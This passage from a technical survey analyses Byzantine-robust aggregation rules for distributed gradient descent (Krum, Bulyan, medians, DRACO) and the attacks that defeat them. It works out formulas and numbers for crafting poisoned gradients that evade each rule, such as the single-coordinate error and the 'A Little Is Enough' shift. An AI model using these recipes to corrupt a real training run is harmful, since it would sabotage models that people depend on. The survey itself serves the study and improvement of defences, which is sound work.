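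As before, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2V, where V = dσ². The squared distance from each honest vector to the average of them all is about V. All f Byzantine workers send the same vector B, which is the honest average plus E in one coordinate, so the squared distance from B to each honest vector is about V + E².

For Brute, the honest subset has a diameter of about √(2V). A subset that contains the f copies of B and n − 2f honest vectors is at least as tight as long as V + E² is no more than 2V. The limit is therefore

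E ≈ √V = √d · σ = √(d/2) · δ.

For a model with 80,000 parameters, the attackers can place an error of up to 200δ, or 283σ, in one coordinate. With a million parameters, the limit rises to 707δ, or 1,000σ. Brute then averages the subset, which multiplies the error by f/(n − f). When 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, a quarter of the error remains.

Krum has no such dilution, because it outputs B itself. The score of B covers n − f − 2 neighbours. Of these, f − 1 are copies at distance zero and the other n − 2f − 1 are honest, at V + E² each. When E² is above V, an honest vector's nearest neighbours are all honest, so its score is about (n − f − 2) · 2V. Krum therefore selects B if

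(n − 2f − 1)(V + E²) < 2(n − f − 2)V, which simplifies to E² < V · (n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1).

When Krum has as many Byzantine workers as it tolerates, n = 2f + 3 and the fraction equals f. The limit is then √f · √d · σ, which is √f times the limit for Brute. Krum's limit is larger because the attackers submit copies of the same vector, and each copy lowers the others' Krum scores by counting as a close neighbor.

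With the exact geometric median, the attackers cannot choose the error freely, because each received vector pulls the output towards itself with the same force, whatever its distance. The output stops where the pull of the f copies balances the opposing pull of the honest vectors, and a larger E does not move it further. Computing this point takes an iterative procedure, and a common shortcut instead returns the received vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others. The shortcut can return B, which gives the attackers a much larger margin. The table shows the resulting error in the aggregated gradient, in multiples of σ.

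| Rule | 4 of 20 Byzantine, d = 80,000 | 4 of 20, d = 1,000,000 | 27 of 57 Byzantine, d = 80,000 | 27 of 57, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute | 71 | 250 | 255 | 900 |
| Exact geometric median | 73 | 260 | 580 | 2,060 |
| Krum | 350 | 1,240 | 1,470 | 5,200 |
| Geometric median, shortcut | 410 | 1,460 | 3,860 | 13,600 |

These figures assume equal, independent noise in every coordinate, which real gradients don't have. The dependence on √d is more robust than the exact figures. Chang and colleagues list an error of order σn√d for Krum in their comparison of the rules, but a bound on the error's total length still allows all of it to fall on a single parameter.

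The attackers do not need to see the honest vectors. Four Byzantine workers can each compute an honest gradient from their own data and average the results. This average is noisier. Its squared distance from each honest vector is about 1.25V, which lowers the limit for Brute from √d·σ to about 0.87√d·σ. The attackers can test different values of E on a simulated copy of the aggregation rule and send the largest one the rule accepts.

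Checking lengths would not stop them either. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the true gradient has length 1 and an honest vector has length about 10. E is also 10 at Brute's limit, so B is about as long as an honest vector.

Krum's limit with 4 of 20 Byzantine workers is E = 12.4 in that example, so a step of size 0.1 moves the chosen weight by 1.24 in one round. The descent condition may still hold in that round, because the true gradient's component in that coordinate is typically about 0.001. The inner product, which gives the first-order estimate of progress, therefore falls only from 1 to about 0.99. After many such rounds, the loss starts to depend strongly on the displaced weight, and the true gradient opposes the displacement. Once the opposing component exceeds about 0.08, the inner product becomes negative and training increases the loss.

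### What happened to the image classifiers

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers, one with about 80,000 parameters for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one with about a million for the photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested Krum and GeoMed with 27 Byzantine workers out of 57, the most that Krum tolerates in a group of that size. Brute cannot run at that scale because it would have to compare about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets in every round, so they tested it with a smaller group.

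On MNIST, the attackers sent false vectors for only the first 50 epochs, but the models trained with Krum and GeoMed stayed spoiled for the remaining 950. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced Krum's accuracy by 33 per cent, and the model trained with GeoMed learned nothing useful. Brute withstood the attack.

The order of the damage fits the table if GeoMed returned one of the received vectors, since that version of GeoMed gives the attackers the largest margin and Brute gives them the smallest. Brute's success depended on the learning rate, though, and in a supplementary experiment on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.5, the attack defeated Brute as well. The learning rate multiplies the error in every round, so a higher one moves the chosen weight further before honest gradients can pull it back.

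The MNIST result is more surprising because training didn't recover even after the attackers stopped. It likely failed to recover because the displaced weight dominated the neuron it fed. A neuron that gives the same extreme output for nearly every image passes back almost no gradient, so honest training can do little to correct it. Bottou listed such plateaus among the places where a gradient can vanish. The result also resembles the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which plain SGD started from bad weights and settled close to them.

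### Did training converge, as promised?

El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the rules do "converge, as promised", but to poor models. Their experiments do not establish convergence, because *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* reports accuracy on test images but no gradient norms. A low, flat accuracy curve could come from a run stuck at a bad stationary point, or from one in which the attackers keep pushing the weights around and the gradient never becomes small.

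The promise also had a condition attached. Krum's theorem requires the true gradient to be longer than η(n, f)·√d·σ. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine,

η² = 2 × [30 + (27 × 28 + 27² × 29)/1] = 43,854,

so η is about 209. For the MNIST model, the gradient would have to be longer than 209 × 283σ, or about 59,000σ. Equivalently, the noise in an honest gradient, √d·σ, would have to be less than 0.5 per cent of the true gradient's length.

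The measurements in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* indicate that real training is far from that. With 5 Byzantine workers among 18, even mini-batches of 256 images did not meet Brute's milder condition. That condition follows from how far Byzantine vectors can move the average. Each Byzantine vector in the selected subset replaces an honest one. Both are within about √(2V) of any honest vector that remains in the subset, so they are at most 2√(2V) apart. At most f of the n − f members are replaced, so the average moves by at most 2√2 · f/(n − f) · √d·σ, and the true gradient has to be longer than this. With 5 of 18, the noise can therefore be at most about 0.9 times as long as the gradient.

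If the 2018 runs were as noisy as the measured ones, their noise was nearly 200 times too large for Krum's theorem to apply. To meet its noise condition, each worker would have needed mini-batches of about nine million images, far more than the 70,000 in MNIST.

So the theorem almost certainly did not guarantee convergence in the Krum experiments. Training could still have converged, because the variance condition is not necessary for convergence. Blanchard and colleagues had warned that where the condition fails, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

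The descent condition itself can fail outside the theorem's range. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a one-parameter example in which six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum selects −0.1, which has the wrong sign, because each Byzantine value has two identical copies and two honest values close to it, giving it the lowest score. For honest values this scattered, the variance condition requires an average of about 2. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* compares such rules to voting, where the Byzantine minority decides if the honest majority does not agree.

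If the variance condition held, the attack would have a much smaller effect. With 27 Byzantine workers among 57, Krum's largest error in one coordinate is 5.2√d·σ, and the condition requires the gradient's length to exceed 209√d·σ. The error would therefore be at most 2.5 per cent of the gradient's length, far too little to reverse a step. It could still be about seven times as large as a typical gradient coordinate in the MNIST model, and 25 times as large in the CIFAR-10 model.

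That is enough to change the outcome in some landscapes, as an adapted version of the two-parameter example shows. It replaces y with 79,999 parameters, each in its own bowl, which start at a total distance of 11 from their minimum instead of 3. The x-component of the gradient does not depend on them, so x follows the same path as before. The true gradient is about 11 long in the first step and still 8 in the fourth. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine and noise just below the variance condition's limit, Krum accepts an error of up to 13 per cent of the gradient's length, which is more than 1 in all four steps. The attackers can therefore add the same 1 to the x-component four times and send training to the bad minimum, while the variance condition holds at every step they attack.

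This adapted example supports the paper's main argument better than the paper's experiments do. It shows that a rule can meet the 2017 definition, with its assumption satisfied while the attack lasts, and still let Byzantine workers choose which minimum the model converges to. The experiments show that, in practice, Krum and GeoMed did not protect the model with realistic mini-batches and nearly half the workers Byzantine, and that a short attack early in training did lasting harm.

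If noise has made the theorem inapplicable, a defender can reduce the noise, for example by using larger mini-batches or averaging each worker's gradients over time. This also shrinks the error that attackers can hide, since the limits above are all proportional to σ. But the factor √d remains, so in a large enough model one coordinate of the aggregate can still be far outside the range of the honest values. El Mhamdi and colleagues addressed that factor with a new rule, Bulyan, which compares the received values coordinate by coordinate.

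## 2018 to 2019: Bulyan and the bound on every coordinate

Bulyan keeps the comparison of whole vectors and adds a comparison of single coordinates, where an oversized error is easy to see. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault present it in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* as an addition to any existing rule A, such as Krum or the geometric median. They named it after a Byzantine general who betrayed his own empire. In each round the server does the following:

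1. It runs A on the received vectors and moves the vector closest to A's output into a selected set. When A is Krum, this is simply Krum's output.
2. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the set holds θ = n − 2f of them.
3. For each coordinate separately, it finds the median of the θ selected values.
4. It averages the β = θ − 2f values closest to that median. These averages, one per coordinate, make up the aggregated gradient.

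With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the server selects 12 vectors and averages 4 values in each coordinate. A vector with a large error in one coordinate can still enter the selected set, as Krum could also choose it. But its value in that coordinate lies far from the median, so the server drops that value. The 4 averaged values can come from different workers in each coordinate, so the output is usually not the average of any 4 vectors.

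The repeated selection takes little more computation than running Krum once, because the server computes the distances between vectors only in the first pass. The total work is of order n²d, the same as for Krum.

### Why 20 workers allow at most four Byzantine ones

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, about twice as many workers as Krum. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 vectors each time it runs, so the server can select at most n − 2f − 2 vectors. The server then discards 2f values in each coordinate and must have at least one left, so n − 2f − 2 > 2f, or n ≥ 4f + 3.

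The original θ = n − 2f is two selections too many. In the running example, the last two selections have only 10 and 9 vectors to choose from, and Krum needs at least 11. Suppose the four Byzantine workers all send the same vector, far from the honest ones. Krum passes over it until nine vectors remain. Each score then covers 9 − 4 − 2 = 3 neighbours, and the three nearest neighbours of each copy are the other copies. Each copy therefore has a score of zero, so Krum selects one, however far it is from the honest vectors.

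The coordinate step removes this vector's values, so the output stays bounded. But the example contradicts a claim used in the convergence proof, that every selected vector lies near the honest ones. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) fixes the problem by setting θ = n − 2f − 2. With 20 workers, the server then selects 10 vectors and averages 2 values per coordinate.

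### How far a kept value can be from honest ones

The proof of the per-coordinate bound uses the values of the θ selected vectors in one coordinate, at most f of which are Byzantine. The server discards the 2f values farthest from the median, and the 2018 proof assumes that at least f of these lie on each side of the median. If a kept value B is Byzantine, only f − 1 other Byzantine values exist, so at least one of the f discarded values on each side must be honest. B therefore lies between two honest values, and its distance from any honest value is at most the distance between some pair of honest ones.

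The assumption about the two sides can fail. Suppose the eight honest values among the twelve selected are −1.4, −1.3, −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the four Byzantine workers all send 0.5. The median is 0 or 0.1, depending on how the server breaks the tie. Either way, the four values closest to the median are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and one copy of 0.5, which is larger than every honest value. Only three values are discarded from the upper side, and all three are Byzantine.

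An argument that Xie and colleagues used for a similar rule repairs the proof. The server keeps the β selected values closest to the median. At least θ − f of the selected values are honest, which is more than β, so at least one honest value is left out, and no kept value is farther from the median than that one. The median lies between two honest values, because fewer than half of the selected values are Byzantine. A kept value therefore differs from any honest value by at most twice the range of the honest values (the largest minus the smallest).

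For normally distributed noise, 16 honest values span about 3.5σ on average, which puts the bound at about 7σ. Without assuming normal noise, the same argument gives 4√(n − f)·σ, or 16σ. The 2018 proof has no such factor because it treats the two honest neighbours of B as independent draws. They are selected by their position, and the outermost of 16 values is typically farther from the mean than a random one.

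This bound does not depend on how the server chose the selected vectors. It would hold for any set in which Byzantine vectors are a minority, including the full set of 20.

The output can satisfy the bound and still be entirely Byzantine. If the four Byzantine vectors are among the twelve selected, the attackers can set a coordinate of the output to any value between the third and the sixth of the eight honest values by giving all four vectors that value there.

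### One unit for both margins

The abstract of the 2018 paper sets a margin of order √d for the older rules against one of order 1/√d for Bulyan, which reads like an improvement by a factor of d. The two figures use different units. The √d counts multiples of the typical disagreement between honest workers in one coordinate, which is about σ. The 1/√d counts multiples of √V, the length of the noise in the whole vector, which the paper writes as σ. Since √V = √d·σ, the improvement is of order √d in either unit. For a model with a million parameters and 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, the largest errors are:

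| Rule | Error in one coordinate, in σ | The same error, in √V |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1,240 | 1.24 |
| Brute | 250 | 0.25 |
| Bulyan, at most | 7 | 0.007 |

With these constants, Bulyan's margin is about 177 times smaller than Krum's and 36 times smaller than Brute's. As models grow, the attackers' influence stays the same relative to the honest noise in the same coordinate, despite the 1/√d factor.

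The last step of the proof also assumes that every coordinate is equally noisy. It bounds the distance between two honest vectors by a multiple of √V, then divides by √d to bound a single coordinate. If 1 per cent of a million coordinates carried all the noise, each of them would have ten times the average σ, and the attackers would have ten times the margin there. If only one coordinate were noisy, the margin would be √V, and dividing by √d would understate it by a factor of 1,000.

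The division is unnecessary because the argument about kept values already works within one coordinate, where it gives a margin proportional to σᵢ, the noise among honest workers in coordinate i. Xie and colleagues state their bounds this way and sum them over all coordinates only at the end. The attackers then gain most in the coordinates where honest workers disagree most, and those coordinates can be important.

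### Does a bounded coordinate lead to a good model?

Damaskinos and colleagues class Bulyan as strongly resilient. Informally, strong resilience describes the state in which training ends. The formal definition, in the *Supplementary proofs* to their paper, instead requires convergence to a stationary point and, for each coordinate, some honest gradient from which the output differs by O(1/√d) on average. The formula omits the noise, so the definition implicitly holds V fixed while d grows. If σ stayed fixed instead, the difference would not shrink as d grows, and Bulyan would not meet the definition.

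Neither paper proves that the formal property implies the informal one, and in general it does not. In the two-parameter landscape of the previous section, a steady push of more than about 0.49 along x moves the parameters out of the good valley from any starting point, including the minimum. A push of 0.1 does so only from starting points between x = −0.10 and x = 0. A per-coordinate bound therefore shrinks the region in which attackers can choose which valley a run ends in, but a run that passes close enough to the ridge can still end up on the wrong side.

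The coordinate-wise median also meets the formal definition of strong resilience, since its output in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest workers' values and it satisfies the 2017 definition. Damaskinos and colleagues nevertheless list only Bulyan and Draco, a scheme based on redundant computation, as strongly resilient.

They also argue that weak resilience is enough against attackers with ordinary resources, because finding the most harmful vector that a rule still accepts would take about 10²⁰ operations per step with 100 workers and a billion parameters. That estimate assumes a regression to a precision of one part in a billion. But the one-coordinate attack has only one unknown, the size of the error, which an attacker can find by trial after computing the distances once. This takes about 10¹³ operations, as many as the server performs each round, so the computation an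 attack requires is a weak reason to prefer a weakly resilient rule.

Convergence still depends on the variance condition. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argues that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-resilience from its base rule because each selected vector lies near the true gradient, so their average does too. But Bulyan computes its output coordinate by coordinate, so the output can lie outside a ball that contains all the selected vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) each have length 1.41, but their coordinate-wise median, (1, 1, 1), has length 1.73. For the median, at least half of the values in each coordinate are at least as far from the true gradient as the median is, so the radius grows by at most a factor of √2. The conclusion still holds, but with a wider angle and therefore a stricter condition on the noise.

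The repeated selection tightens the condition further, because fewer honest vectors remain for later runs of Krum. In the tenth selection only 11 vectors remain, four of which may be Byzantine, and Krum's constant η rises from 9.55 to 15.7.

In 2019 El-Mhamdi and colleagues defended the variance condition as a requirement that every such method shares. They accepted that it fails once a model has converged and the true gradient is small, and they recommended early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data starts to fall. Early stopping addresses only the end of training, though, and the measurements described earlier found that the noise was already too large for Multi-Krum in the first 100 steps of training an image classifier.

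### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The 2018 experiments used 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, exactly the minimum of 4f + 3 workers that Bulyan needs. Bulyan ran with Krum as its base rule, so it selected 21 vectors and averaged 3 values per coordinate. The attackers used the one-coordinate attack, and the baseline averaged only the honest gradients.

On MNIST, with mini-batches of 83 images and an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and GeoMed again produced ineffective models, although the Byzantine share had fallen from nearly half to less than a quarter. Bulyan matched the accuracy of the honest average. With an initial learning rate of 0.2, Krum and GeoMed withstood the attack but learned much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.25, only Bulyan was unaffected over 1,000 epochs.

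The results support the claim that Bulyan stops this attack. They are weaker evidence of strong resilience in general, because the attack puts its whole error in one coordinate, which is the kind of error Bulyan's second stage removes. An attacker who knows about that stage would spread small shifts over many coordinates, and a 2019 attack that did so defeated Bulyan.

### What Bulyan costs

Bulyan discards much of the honest workers' computation, so it can lag behind plain averaging when no worker attacks. In a run with 39 honest workers and f set to 9, it lagged when mini-batches were very small, but the gap became small at about 24 images per mini-batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

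In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues combined Bulyan with Multi-Krum, so that averages of several vectors, instead of single vectors, enter the last step. Their theoretical estimate is that, without Byzantine workers, this version progresses (n − 2f − 2)/n times as fast as averaging, or half as fast with 20 workers and f = 4. The *Supplementary proofs* give the square root of that ratio, which is 0.71 for the same example. The two figures are compatible if the half refers to the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy and the 0.71 to the accuracy after a given number of steps.

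The server also has more work to do, which Damaskinos and colleagues measured with 19 workers, f = 4 and an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters. Unmodified TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19 per cent longer and Bulyan 43 per cent longer. Aggregation accounted for 52 per cent of Bulyan's running time. That share falls for models whose gradients take longer to compute, and Bulyan scaled better with the number of workers on ResNet50, a larger network.

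Medians also cause a less visible problem. Suppose only a rare kind of image produces a gradient for some weight, and about one honest worker in five draws one each round. The other workers send zero. Among the selected vectors, the median in that coordinate and the values nearest to it are all zero, so the server never updates the weight, although the average gradient is not zero. The per-coordinate bound still holds, because zero is an honest value. The 2018 paper states that Bulyan adds no bias, meaning that its output stays in the same cone around the true gradient, but the claim of no bias is too strong when the noise is skewed.

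Skew may also explain a result of Damaskinos and colleagues for the coordinate-wise median. Without any attack, it matched the accuracy of averaging after the same number of updates when mini-batches held 250 images, but with 20 images the model never reached the same accuracy. They attribute the difference to noise, because the median uses only one gradient. For symmetric, roughly normal noise, however, the median of 19 values has only about one and a half times the variance of their average. Gradients from small mini-batches are more skewed than those from large ones, which would bias the median more.

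### Medians without the selection step

Xie and colleagues reached a per-coordinate guarantee more directly in early 2018. They define dimensional (α, f)-resilience, which applies the 2017 definition to their wider threat model, where up to f values in every coordinate may be false. The coordinate-wise median satisfies it. In each coordinate the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so its expected squared error is at most (n − f)σᵢ². Their other rule, mean-around-median, averages the n − f values closest to the median (16 of 20 in the running example). It resembles the last step of Bulyan without the selection before it.

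The median and mean-around-median both tolerate any f below n/2 and take time of order nd. With 20 workers, they tolerate up to 9 Byzantine workers, while Bulyan tolerates 4. At f = 4, their variance conditions require the gradient's norm to exceed 4.0√d·σ for the median and 12.6√d·σ for mean-around-median. The larger constant does not show that mean-around-median is worse, because its proof uses the crude inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² several times.

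In practice, mean-around-median was the better of the two. In one experiment on MNIST, 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Mean-around-median trained as if there were no attack. Krum trained more slowly but reached the same accuracy. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both converged to bad solutions.

In each coordinate, the six enormous values all lie on the same side. Mean-around-median discards these six and averages the 14 honest ones. The median of all 20 values falls between the fourth and fifth honest values from that side, about half a σ from the honest values' centre and always in the direction opposite to their sum. This shift is well within the per-coordinate bound, but in the noisy million-parameter example the typical coordinate of the true gradient is only a tenth of σ, so the shift can outweigh it. A bound of a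 few σ on every coordinate does not ensure descent unless the gradient is large compared with the noise.

The coordinate-wise rules have a clear advantage when the corrupted values are scattered across workers. Xie and colleagues flipped four bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. Training continued only under the two coordinate-wise rules. The same was true when the model was split over 20 servers and an attacker multiplied randomly chosen values on one server by −10²⁰.

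### Recovering the honest sum exactly

*DRACO* (2018) removes the leeway altogether by having several workers compute the same gradients, so that the server can correct false answers instead of estimating the gradient despite them. The simplest version uses repetition. Suppose 18 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, form two groups of nine. Every member of a group computes the gradients of the same nine mini-batches and sends their sum. At least five members of each group are honest and send identical vectors, so the server takes the majority vector from each group and adds the two. A second version spreads the mini-batches over the workers in a cyclic pattern and uses an error-correcting code to recover the sum.

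The server obtains exactly the sum that 18 honest workers would have produced. This holds for any σ, d and gradient length, without a variance condition. Training follows the same path as an honest run on the same mini-batches, so this method achieves strong resilience in the informal sense, with no gap between what the bound guarantees and where training ends.

However, DRACO must send each mini-batch to at least 2f + 1 workers. With only 2f, the f Byzantine workers could all return the same false vector, and the server could not determine which of two equally supported vectors was correct. For f = 4, each worker computes nine mini-batches but contributes the progress of one. Damaskinos and colleagues found that DRACO processed mini-batches at least ten times more slowly than their own system. Part of the gap may be due to software, since DRACO ran on PyTorch and the rest on TensorFlow.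 DRACO's encoding and decoding can also take several times as long as computing the gradients.

Redundant computation also requires the workers to share the data and agree on its order. This is possible in a data centre, but not among hospitals or phones that keep their data private.

*DETOX*, by Rajput, Wang and colleagues, combines redundancy with robust aggregation to reduce computation. The workers in each small group compute the same gradients and vote, and a robust rule then aggregates the winning vectors. If 18 workers form six groups of three, four Byzantine workers can decide the vote in at most two groups, and each gradient is computed three times instead of nine. Rajput and colleagues show that the time per round can grow almost linearly with the number of workers. False vectors that win their votes still reach the robust rule, so the rule's leeway and its assumptions about noise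 also apply here.

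## 2019: attacks that stay close to the honest gradients

Bulyan stops a large error in one coordinate, but attackers can spread an error of the same total length over all of them. When 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, the distance Krum tolerates allows a shift of 1,240σ in one coordinate of a million-parameter model, or 1.24σ in every coordinate. About one in five honest values lies more than 1.24σ from its mean, so a rule that examines each coordinate separately would not treat the shifted values as outliers.

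Two papers from 2019 describe attacks that exploit this closeness. *A Little Is Enough*, by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, describes an attack that pushes every coordinate a short way in a fixed direction. In *Fall of Empires*, by Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta, the attackers send vectors that point slightly against the gradient.

### The same small shift in every round

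In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the Byzantine workers estimate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values in each coordinate j. They then all send the same vector B, with

Bⱼ = μⱼ + z·σⱼ,

where z is the size of the shift. They can make the estimates from gradients they compute on their own data, so they do not need to see what the honest workers send. (The workers in this paper return updated parameters instead of gradients. After a single training step the two differ only by a known vector and the factor γ, so the analysis is the same.)

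The attack does damage because its shift adds up over many rounds, while honest noise mostly cancels. In the earlier model with one parameter x, half the labels are 0 and half are 2, so the true gradient is x − 1 and σ is 1. If the aggregated gradient always contains an extra 0.5σ, the average step is zero where x − 1 + 0.5 = 0. Training therefore settles at x = 0.5 instead of 1, with a loss of 0.625 instead of 0.5, and a smaller learning rate only makes it settle there more precisely. The same shift moves the resting point further when the loss is flatter. With a curvature of 0.1 instead of 1, it would move by 5 instead of 0.5.

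Early in training, the descent condition does not prevent this. In the noisy million-parameter example, the true gradient has length 1, and a shift of 1σ in every coordinate has length 10. But the shift has the same sign everywhere, while the gradient has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative coordinates, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The shift therefore changes the inner product with the true gradient by only about 0.01, from a value of 1. Each step still makes first-order progress, but all the weights drift in one direction until the true gradient is large enough to counteract the shift.

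The false vector looks ordinary only when each coordinate is checked separately. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the sum of an honest vector's million coordinates typically varies by about 1,000σ, while a shift of 1σ in every coordinate changes that sum by 1,000,000σ. Krum, the median and Bulyan don't compute this sum, and attackers who expected the check could shift some coordinates up and others down. Some estimators from robust statistics search all directions for excess variance. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, set them aside as too slow, because their computing time grows with the square of d.

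### How n and f determine the shift

Baruch and colleagues chose z so that the false value becomes the median. A value at the median survives any rule that keeps the values nearest to the median. The calculation has three steps:

1. A majority of n workers is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋. The f Byzantine workers all send the same value, so they need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest workers whose values lie even farther out.
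2. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the share of them below μ + zσ is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. The attackers take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

If 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, they need 2 more to reach a majority of 26, so s = 2. Then (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which corresponds to z = 1.75 in the normal table.

The third step mistakenly draws the s workers from all n workers instead of the n − f honest ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* wrote the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), and Karimireddy and colleagues also use that version. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, it gives z = 1.43. At 1.75σ, two or more of the 26 honest workers lie beyond the false value in only about 28 per cent of coordinates, so the attackers do not control the median "with high probability", contrary to the paper's claim.

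| Byzantine workers | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 1.75σ | 1.43σ |
| 12 of 51 | 0.60σ | 0.36σ |
| 4 of 20 | 0.39σ | 0.16σ |

The tolerated shift falls quickly as the Byzantine share drops, because the attackers then need more honest workers on their side of the median. Shifts larger than these values can do more damage, because a false value beyond the median can still be near enough for the rule to keep it, and it then pulls the average farther. *FedSECA* (2024) found that the z calculated from the number of workers was ineffective in a federation with few participants, and used a value slightly above 1 instead.

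### What the shift did to CIFAR-10

The experiments in *A Little Is Enough* used 51 workers and the two network designs from the Bulyan paper. Without attackers, the MNIST model reached 96.1 per cent accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model 59.6 per cent.

In a preliminary test, every worker, honest or not, added the same multiple of σ to each coordinate and the server took the plain average, so the shift reached the model undiluted. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell to 28.4 per cent with a shift of 0.5σ, 20.9 per cent with 1σ and 17.5 per cent with 1.5σ. On MNIST it fell less, to 89.0, 82.4 and 77.8 per cent. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being an easier task, on which the workers soon agree about the direction of the gradient, leaving less variation in which to hide a shift.

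In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20 per cent of the workers (about 10 of 51) were Byzantine and shifted every coordinate by 1σ. The trimmed mean in this test averages the n − 2f values closest to the median in each coordinate, which is Bulyan's last stage applied to all the workers. Accuracy fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan, 45 per cent under the trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging. These falls must be relative to the baseline, because baseline accuracy was only 59.6 per cent.

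A rough calculation with independent, normally distributed noise explains the order. The second column of the table lists the shift that remains in the aggregated gradient.

| Rule | Estimated remaining shift | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 0.7σ to 0.8σ | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain averaging | 0.2σ | 28% | about 43% |

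Krum outputs the false vector itself. At 1σ, that vector's squared distance from each honest vector is V + V = 2V, the same as between two honest vectors. The nine identical copies are at distance zero, so the false vector gets the lowest score. The model receives the full shift, and its accuracy falls to 20 per cent, almost exactly the result of the preliminary test at 1σ.

Bulyan selects vectors by running Krum repeatedly, and Krum picks the copies first, so 9 or 10 of the 31 selected vectors are false. The false share rises from a fifth of the workers to nearly a third of the selected vectors, and the median moves towards the false value. About half of the 11 values that Bulyan then averages are false.

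In each coordinate, the trimmed mean keeps the 31 of 51 workers' values that are nearest the median. The median is already about 0.3σ off centre, and all ten false values are among those 31. The 20 discarded values are therefore all honest, and most of them lie on the side that would have balanced the shift. Plain averaging keeps them, which reduces the shift to 10/51 of a σ.

So averaging did best because it discarded nothing, but it is not a defence, since a single malicious worker can still set the average to any vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who do not know the server's aggregation rule can use one worker for that attack and the rest for the small shift.

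With only 5 per cent of the workers Byzantine and the same 1σ shift, accuracy under Krum still fell by 33 per cent. A single false vector shifted by less than 1σ is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to each other, so one attacker is enough.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack on a stronger network, ResNet-20, with 4 of 10 workers Byzantine and a shift of only 0.3σ. Honest training reached 91.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all ended between 21 and 23 per cent. Krum is not meant for 4 attackers among 10 workers, but it did no better with 3. Zeno, a rule that scores each gradient on a small sample of data, ended at 33 per cent.

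### Why 1.5σ on MNIST?

The MNIST test had 12 Byzantine workers among 51 and used a shift of 1.5σ. A majority is 26 workers, so s = 26 − 12 = 14, and (51 − 14)/51 = 0.725 gives z ≈ 0.6. The corrected formula gives z ≈ 0.36. The test shift was about 2.5 to 4 times as large as the method allows.

*A Little Is Enough* explains that 1.5 leaves room below 1.75 for errors in estimating μ and σ. But 1.75 comes from the example with 24 attackers among 50 workers, and the paper doesn't adjust it for 12 among 51.

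The paper's remarks on Bulyan suggest a better justification for 1.5σ. Bulyan uses Krum to select 51 − 24 = 27 vectors, and if Krum lets all 12 false ones through, they make up 44 per cent of the set. Applied to 12 of 27, the published formula gives about 1.45σ (the corrected one gives 1.1σ). On that assumption, the published formula would justify 1.5σ against Bulyan's last stage, but not against the other rules in the test.

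Against the trimmed mean, a shift of 1.5σ is probably larger than the attackers should want. With normal noise, the 27 values nearest the median extend about 1.1σ from it, which is just where the false values start. Few false values are therefore included, and the aggregate moves by roughly 0.3σ. A shift of 1σ would have moved it by about 0.6σ. Against Krum, the distance calculation that gave a limit of 1.24σ for 4 attackers among 20 workers gives 1.36σ for 12 among 51, so Krum should have selected an honest vector at 1.5σ.

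According to Baruch and colleagues, Krum selected the false vector and did worst of all the rules on MNIST, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean. Averaging again did best, although its shift of 0.35σ is no smaller than the estimate for the trimmed mean. The normal, independent model that fits the CIFAR-10 results so well clearly misses something about the MNIST gradients. It may be missing skewed noise, which makes median-based rules lose accuracy even without an attack. The MNIST result shows that a 1.5σ shift does harm, but it doesn't test the formula.

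### Is the attack outside the defences' assumptions?

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether its message was a tautology, because it shows that defences fail where their working assumptions do not hold. The assumption here is low noise, and the published abstract explicitly describes the attack as possible when the variance between the workers' gradients is high enough.

The objection is correct about the theorems. Where the variance condition holds, the small shift can be at most 13 per cent of the gradient's length when 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, the same limit as for the one-coordinate error, so it could not keep the model far from every stationary point.

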